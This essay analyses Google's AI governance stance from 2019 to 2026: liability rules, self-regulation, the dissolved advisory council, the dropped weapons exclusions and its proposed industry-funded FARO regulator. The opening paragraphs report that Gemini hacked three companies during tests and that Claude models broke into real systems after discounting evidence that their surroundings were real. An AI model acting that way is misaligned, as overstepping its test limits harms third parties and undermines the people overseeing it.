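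Google's 2019 advice to start in simulation is still good, provided that somebody checks that the simulation is closed. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for such tests. Google meant its agreed workflows and documents to fill this kind of gap.

The certification scheme would have done little, however. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so no single sector's regulator is responsible for it, and a model still in testing may have no certification mark to lose. The regulator would also have needed to know about the problem, and Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anthropic judged its own Claude models more harshly after they broke into real systems in similar tests. *An alignment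 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) called their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The two companies' judgements may differ because the models behaved differently, but each company was assessing its own model.

### Persons, machines and blame

If one of the three companies had lost valuable data, it might have blamed Irregular for the open connection or Google for a model that guesses passwords. Some people have proposed avoiding such disputes by making AI systems legal persons, which could owe damages themselves. Google rejected this, agreeing with an open letter that AI experts sent to the European Commission in April 2018. Google called legal personhood unnecessary, because some person or company would always be liable under existing law, and impractical, because nobody can punish a machine without consciousness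 or feelings. It also called the idea immoral, because responsibility belongs to humans, and open to abuse, because criminals could hide behind their machines.

The last argument is the most convincing, because a company could assign its riskiest work to an AI "person" with no money, leaving victims with nobody worth suing. The argument about punishment would also apply to companies, which don't have feelings either, yet courts fine them all the time. Google was also too confident that someone would always be liable. On the next page it described a "growing concern" that responsibility for complex systems could become so diffuse that nobody can reliably assign blame.

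Google argued that organisations should remain responsible for their decisions whether or not they use AI to make them, and that companies supplying AI should warn their clients about its limitations. It also asked governments to clarify what else suppliers should do, for instance if a client misuses a system and refuses to stop.

### Strict and joint liability

Under strict liability, an injured person can recover damages without proving that anyone was at fault. In 2018, the European Commission was considering whether to extend this rule to stand-alone software. Google objected that "anyone involved in making an AI system" could then be liable for problems they didn't know about and couldn't influence. It expected this to discourage innovation and competition, and to misplace blame when an AI system had merely passed on someone else's error.

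An endnote to the paper weakens this objection. Google explained there that under the EU law of the time, the injured person still had to prove a defect in the product, the damage, and a causal link between them. A supplier whose component worked properly was therefore not liable just because it took part. Google was right that strict liability covers defects a careful maker didn't know about. The usual justification is that the maker can insure against such defects and spread the cost over its customers, which a patient cannot do. Google also noted that physical medical devices already faced strict liability, but didn't argue that this had stifled the device industry.

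"Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance" made a better case against liability for "defective information". Its example was a navigation app whose maker has to pay because the app had no information about a flooded road. Even then, a court could ask whether users were entitled to expect the app to have that information, and the answer would be different for a flood that began ten minutes ago than for a bridge that closed last year.

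Joint liability lets an injured person recover full damages from any one of several responsible parties. Google thought this rule would make small companies less careful, because claimants would seek compensation from large ones instead.

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks a patient's scan as clear, and a year later doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan. The patient's losses come to €800,000. A court finds a large software company 25% responsible and the small supplier of its image-recognition model 75% responsible. Under joint liability, the patient can collect all €800,000 from the large company, which can then usually claim €600,000 back from the supplier. If that claim succeeds, the supplier pays the same as if the patient had sued it directly, and has the same reason to be careful.

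The claim may fail because the supplier is bankrupt. The large company then bears the missing €600,000, whereas without joint liability the patient would. So the rule mostly determines who bears the risk that a supplier can't pay, and abolishing it wouldn't make a bankrupt supplier more careful. The large company chose the supplier and could have demanded proof of insurance, while the patient has probably never heard of the supplier. Google would often be the large company in such a case, so it has a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

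### Caps, safe harbours and insurance

Google wanted changes to general liability law only after "thorough research" showed that existing law was failing. If high-risk areas such as healthcare or aviation needed more, it said governments should write narrow rules for those sectors. It said governments could also consider liability caps, safe harbours or compulsory insurance.

A liability cap makes a company's exposure predictable, but someone else has to bear any loss above it. With a cap of €500,000, the patient in the example would bear €300,000 herself unless another scheme covered it. Google cited nuclear power and orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as precedents. Nuclear operators often have capped liability, but the same laws typically make them strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, so victims get something in exchange. Orphan drugs are an odd precedent because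 the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encourages companies mainly through tax credits and exclusive marketing rights rather than liability caps.

A safe harbour from liability could reward companies for following good procedures, but it could also leave an injured patient without compensation if the procedures were poor. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Tool Builders and Their Users*, a response to the 2019 paper, credited Google with raising important issues but cited internet regulation as a lesson in why incentives matter. In the US, a 1996 statute protects online platforms from most liability for what users post, however little care the platforms take. Copyright law gives them a reason to act, because it protects them only if they remove infringing material after a valid complaint. Protecting AI companies on the condition that they display a safety mark they award themselves would be risky, though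 Google didn't propose that.

Compulsory insurance is the most promising of the three for the patient. Google suggested it where liability disputes are expensive and the threat of being sued does little to prevent harm. But ordinary liability insurance pays only once someone is liable, so she would still have to win her case unless the scheme paid regardless of fault. Google did not specify how the scheme should be designed.

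### The patient's claim under each system

Google's default would leave the general law as it was in 2019. The patient could sue the hospital for negligence, or try to show that the software company had been careless. She might also claim under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, but it was unclear whether that covered stand-alone software.

Google said that if Europe wanted strict liability for AI that determines medical treatment, it could update its rules on medical devices. A patient harmed by such AI would then no longer need to prove carelessness. She would still have to prove the defect, probably with little access to the company's data, and a safe harbour or a cap might limit her claim. Google also wanted companies to escape liability, under any system, if they could show that they "did not proximately cause a reasonably foreseeable harmful outcome". This defence would bring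 back part of the argument about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

The EU chose the general reform that Google had advised against. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so if the hospital's program went on sale in 2025 and its maker hasn't substantially modified it since, the old rules apply even to a tumour missed in 2028.

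If the program is new enough, the patient must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this somewhat easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

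Proving the defect may be the patient's hardest task. Suppose the software finds 95% of tumours, as its maker promised. It will miss five in every 100, so it could have missed hers without being defective. She would have a better case if the disclosed records showed that the maker had hardly tested it on patients like her. She also needs to show that the miss harmed her, since the software didn't cause the tumour. If earlier treatment would have made no difference, she has no claim for the delay.

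If she succeeds, the large software company and its supplier are jointly liable, and neither a contract nor a national law can cap what they owe her. The large company can generally recover money from the supplier, but one exception gives some support to Google's worry about small firms. If the supplier was a small enterprise when it sold the component, the large company may have agreed in advance, by contract, not to claim the money back. The supplier could then escape most of the cost of its own mistake.

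The directive meets some of Google's other concerns. It doesn't treat information as a product, so a wrong fact in an e-book doesn't create strict liability. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to meet. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

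The withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive matters most to people whose harm falls outside the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The 2024 directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a loan that a bank's software wrongly refused. The rejected borrower has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault, which is roughly the approach Google favored in 2019.

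## Self-regulation, its critics and Google's later conduct

Google expected self-regulation and co-regulation to suffice "in the vast majority of instances", for three main reasons. The first was that existing laws already applied to AI. The second was that experts in each sector, together with the people building AI, were "largely well placed" to spot new risks and reduce them, in consultation with governments and civil society. The third was that AI was at an early stage, so rules had to be flexible enough to keep up with it.

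The first reason is an argument for law, because when a court punishes a bank for discrimination, the bank's own rules have already failed. In the launch post, Google made only this argument and didn't mention self-regulation. The second reason is plausible, since engineers usually see a fault before a regulator does, but a company that spots a risk may lose money by acting on it. Flexibility lets a company loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them.

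Google made an exception for "contentious" uses, which it wanted governments to decide on. It thought that leaving these decisions to companies would be "undemocratic", even if the companies were impartial and responsible. Such uses greatly and irrevocably increase the harm that someone could do, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. The examples included new weapons and applications that would end people's ability to be anonymous in a crowd or "to trust in what you see".

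The exception is broader than Google suggested. Anyone can now generate a convincing fake video, so the last example describes an ordinary consumer product. Google seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), it asked Congress to require watermarks and records of origin for generative AI services, and cited its own SynthID as an example of a watermark.

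### How Google decided what to release

The last objective of the AI Principles committed Google to limiting harmful uses of its technology. The 2019 paper described how Google applied this when deciding whether to share research. Reviewers ask what the technology is mainly for, how easily it could be adapted to do harm, and whether anyone is likely to have the skill and motive to do so. They also ask whether the technology is a breakthrough or something others have nearly achieved, and whether Google is publishing a paper for everyone or building a custom product for a contentious customer.

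One group of questions goes beyond the 2018 objective. Reviewers consider whether anyone could detect and block misuse, and whether guidance on responsible use would help honest users more than it would alert dishonest ones. Google may hold the work back until a defence exists.

This kind of weighing led Google to open-source Android and TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, but to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Such a service would have let other developers build face matching into their own software, whether to unlock a door or to identify people at a protest. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the cloud division's reviewers proposed not to offer one until the company had worked through the technical and policy questions, and a council of senior executives agreed in 2018. Google later released a restricted tool that recognises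 only celebrities, after having the non-profit BSR assess the tool's effects on human rights. Google said the assessment had influenced both the design and the conditions of use.

Google's test of whether a technology is unique gives it the least reason for restraint where commercial pressure is strongest, because refusing to sell something prevents less harm if rivals already sell it. To its credit, Google held back on facial recognition anyway, but police forces could still buy the technology from Amazon. Microsoft gave up less than Google, since it sold facial recognition, but it asked for legislation that would bind its competitors too, which would have affected Amazon's customers.

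Google's internal review process also led it to give up business in credit scoring. In 2019 a review committee in the cloud division decided against a product for judging creditworthiness because it could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee confirmed the decision in 2020, and Google then paused custom credit projects for clients. Companies already risk lawsuits under discrimination law over lending, so the example supports Google's claim about self-regulation "informed by current laws" better than it supports voluntary rules alone.

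### Two failures of existing law

Daniel Weitzner, an internet policy specialist at MIT, wrote the German Marshall Fund's response to the 2019 paper. He disputed the claim that existing approaches had been "largely successful" and gave two counterexamples.

The first was COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The software's maker answered that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. People can disagree about which measure matters, as they can about the two ways to lend fairly. Weitzner argued that the law had not settled the question and that many courts went on using the software. He doubted that a legal system unable to control COMPAS,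 which was a set of fixed rules, could control more complex AI.

His second example was facial recognition. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial systems for guessing gender from a face made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Google's 2019 paper cited the same study as a success because the researchers had used Facets, one of Google's free tools for examining data. Both readings have some support. Microsoft and IBM quickly corrected their systems after the findings, which is how self-regulation is supposed to work. But Amazon blamed users for similar errors, and no regulator required it to do more.

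COMPAS is the stronger example against existing law, but it doesn't show much about self-regulation by technology companies, because its customers were courts and governments could have stopped buying it at any time.

Like Google, Weitzner didn't want a separate field of AI law. He wanted existing agencies to have more technical staff, better tools for testing AI, and the legal power to compel careless companies to change. Google had offered to help with the technical work but said little about new legal powers. Weitzner also warned that limits on liability in early software licences had led to "radical underinvestment in security" during the PC era.

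### Ethics as a substitute for law

Scholars have also criticized corporate AI ethics more generally. *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) points out that voluntary principles lack binding ways to ensure compliance, and reports the worry that companies use them to pre-empt or weaken stricter rules. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, describes how companies can do this by insisting that AI is too complicated for regulation to capture and offering ethics instead. But it accepts that self-regulation is tolerable in some cases.

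Defenders reply that voluntary rules are available immediately, while laws take years. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) makes this case and argues that Google, Microsoft and IBM have set up reviews and invested in tools against bias, which suggests that the most committed companies are doing more than "ethics washing". Google's decisions on facial recognition and credit are better evidence for this than a review board, because Google turned down revenue. This argument only covers the most committed companies, though, and a law is mostly needed for the others.

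The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research on how employees and outsiders influence AI companies. Workers leaked information about Project Maven to the media, then used the coverage to organise against the contract. Research by non-profits encouraged workers and investors to campaign over police use of facial recognition, and the 2020 protests against racism finally pushed several competing companies to change their practices. If that account is right, much of what looks like self-regulation depends on pressure that a company doesn't control and that may not last.

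### An advisory council that never met

Google's AI reviewers were all employees, and in March 2019 the company tried to add outsiders. VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) described the existing structure as a team for initial assessments, a team of senior experts, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. Google had already completed more than 100 reviews this way. The new Advanced Technology External Advisory Council would discuss difficult questions under the AI Principles, and Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* named facial recognition and fairness as examples. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April.

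Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already declined to serve.

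*Google weighs in with its own AI ethics ideas*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, had dismissed the council as "just another form of lobbying". Google's motive is hard to know, and outside advice could have been useful regardless. A bigger weakness was that the council could only advise. Employee pressure, which had led to the AI Principles, also ended this attempt to have outsiders examine how Google applied them. Google still consulted outside experts afterwards, for example through BSR, but its own executives made the final decisions.

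Google's internal process also had problems. In December 2020 Gebru, by then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google later changed its research reviews to make them more consistent and transparent. Withholding research can protect the public, as Google explained in its 2019 White Paper, but it can also protect the company, and outsiders had no good way to tell which it had done in this case.

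### "While self-regulation is vital, it is not enough"

Google was more open to regulation in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, which contains the sentence above. The document is undated but most likely from early 2023. Weights & Biases' *Google's New AI Regulation Recommendations*, posted on 17 April, treated it as new and mentioned the petition for a six-month pause in AI development, which appeared in March 2023. Google's *Policy perspectives*, a list of its policy papers with entries up to January 2022, doesn't include it.

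The change was gradual. In *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020), Google had already wanted regulators to combine broad guidance on good processes with flexible rules for particular applications. Google now accepted that governments should set boundaries, "including in the form of regulation". It also proposed that organisations hire qualified independent auditors to check their governance periodically, whereas the 2019 paper had suggested outside audits only in select cases.

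These audits would examine processes, so an auditor might confirm that a bank monitors its lending software and has a complaints procedure without testing whether the software treats two groups differently. Google also wanted the organisation that uses an AI system to carry out the risk assessment, because a supplier of general-purpose components can't verify what its clients do with them. That is often true, but this arrangement would put most of the work on Google's customers.

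Google still wanted regulation to focus on applications rather than "the science of AI itself", and compared AI to mathematics and biology, which have no general regulator. Biology is a poor example, since governments restrict work with dangerous pathogens whether the laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon. They do so because the material itself is dangerous. In 2026, Google made much the same argument about the most capable AI models.

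### The end of the four exclusions

In February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions from the AI Principles, including the ones on weapons and surveillance, so the principles no longer rule out any kind of product. The revised text still refers to human oversight, international law and human rights, but as aims for Google's work in general.

In the part of its explanation reported by Common Dreams (2025), Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and various democracies had published frameworks that companies could follow. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI, and said that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security.

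The point about common frameworks doesn't explain much, because neither the G7's code of conduct for AI developers nor ISO's standard for managing AI forbids companies from building weapons, so they couldn't replace the exclusions. The national security argument is more serious. Someone who believes that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves may reasonably object when a supplier refuses to help, and the 2019 paper had said that governments should decide how society puts AI to contentious uses. But the paper also said that experts could "decide not to pursue certain legal applications". Keeping the exclusions would have been consistent with both statements, since elected governments could still have bought weapons from someone else.

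The revision is the clearest evidence against relying on self-regulation for dangerous uses. Google removed its rule on weapons rather than breaking it, and did not need any outside body to agree. By 2026 it had the new Pentagon contract.

### A regulator funded by the industry

In June 2026 Google proposed a new regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Google called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it and could veto its rules. It would work as follows:

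- **Membership:** a company joins if it has developed a frontier model. At first this could mean a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A test of what models can do would soon replace that figure, based on whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Company frameworks:** each member publishes its own framework, with risk thresholds, safeguards, security measures and plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, it attests to the FARO that it has followed the framework and tested the model appropriately.
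- **Audits:** independent auditors check every year whether the company followed its framework. Once the FARO has technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves.
- **Confidentiality:** auditors work from predefined sets of documents. The company can respond to their findings and plan corrections before the report is final, and the report then goes to the FARO in confidence.
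- **Board:** independent directors sit with industry representatives, in proportions that Google did not specify.

The computing threshold would already be a problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Google described the figure as a placeholder, and his observation is a good reason to replace it quickly.

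The proposal is still co-regulation, so Google could say it has held the same view since 2019, but the kind of co-regulation has changed a lot.

| | 2019 paper | FARO proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Particular uses of AI, sector by sector | The most capable models, whatever their use |
| Who checks | The maker, for the proposed safety mark; sector regulators may check later if concerns arise | Independent auditors, every year |
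| Who supervises | Existing regulators for each sector | A new body under a federal agency |
| What applies to ordinary AI | Mostly existing law | Mostly existing law, with some amendments |

The first annual audits would only hold companies to their own promises, so a vague framework would make them easier to pass. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, skips the test, and releases the model in January. An auditor notices in June. The company runs the test and submits a plan to avoid a repeat, and the FARO receives a confidential report. People who used the model for five months might never hear about it. Google wants confidentiality to protect intellectual property and stop attackers from exploiting security findings. Those are good reasons to leave out technical details, but not to hide whether a company kept its promise.

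Google pointed to existing bodies with a similar structure. One, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, set voluntary standards for the power grid until Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout hit some 50 million people. Congress created another, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 because accountants had policed themselves badly before the collapse of Enron. Both examples support Google's case for binding rules under federal supervision more than they support the 2019 paper's confidence in voluntary ones.

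### Gondwe's criticism

Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI at the University of Alabama, accepted in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that regulators need the industry's expertise. But he objected that the companies would help pay for the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He also worried that Google wanted the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator with that task might come to treat a company's release date as a matter of national interest.

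He proposed a board with a public-interest majority, funding required by law and administered independently, public summaries of audits, and limits on people moving between the FARO and the companies. These changes would fit within Google's plan. The accounting board already goes further than a public-interest majority, since the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints all five members and only two may be accountants.

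Gondwe also objects to what the FARO leaves out. Google proposes a new regulator for cyberattacks and biological weapons but would leave most other harms to existing law. Gondwe gives the example of a local newsroom that loses readers because chatbots summarise its reporting. Each summary may be legal, but together they could put the newsroom out of business. He is right that existing law deals badly with harm that builds up this way. That doesn't mean the FARO should handle it, because experts on biological weapons would be poor judges of the news business. Competition and copyright law seem more promising, if legislators are willing to change them.

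He also questioned Google's hope that other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified. Doing so would save them money, but they would rely on American priorities, and a model that passes a test for biological risks may still work badly in Swahili.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under Google's plan, a private body would do most of this work, with a federal agency above it.

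The mildest bill is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas Google would have the company attest that it had done its own checks. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while Google would give auditors a predefined set of documents. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

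Under Google's plan, a FARO could pay market salaries, which a government department usually can't, and it might update technical standards faster than Congress could. But the power to stop a release matters most when a company and its regulator disagree, and Google's paper is vague about who would make the final decision about a particular model.

There are two other differences. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, while Google thinks the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on AI issues that matter to national security. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Google could have faced a claim for any damage from Gemini's break-ins in May, despite Irregular's mistake.
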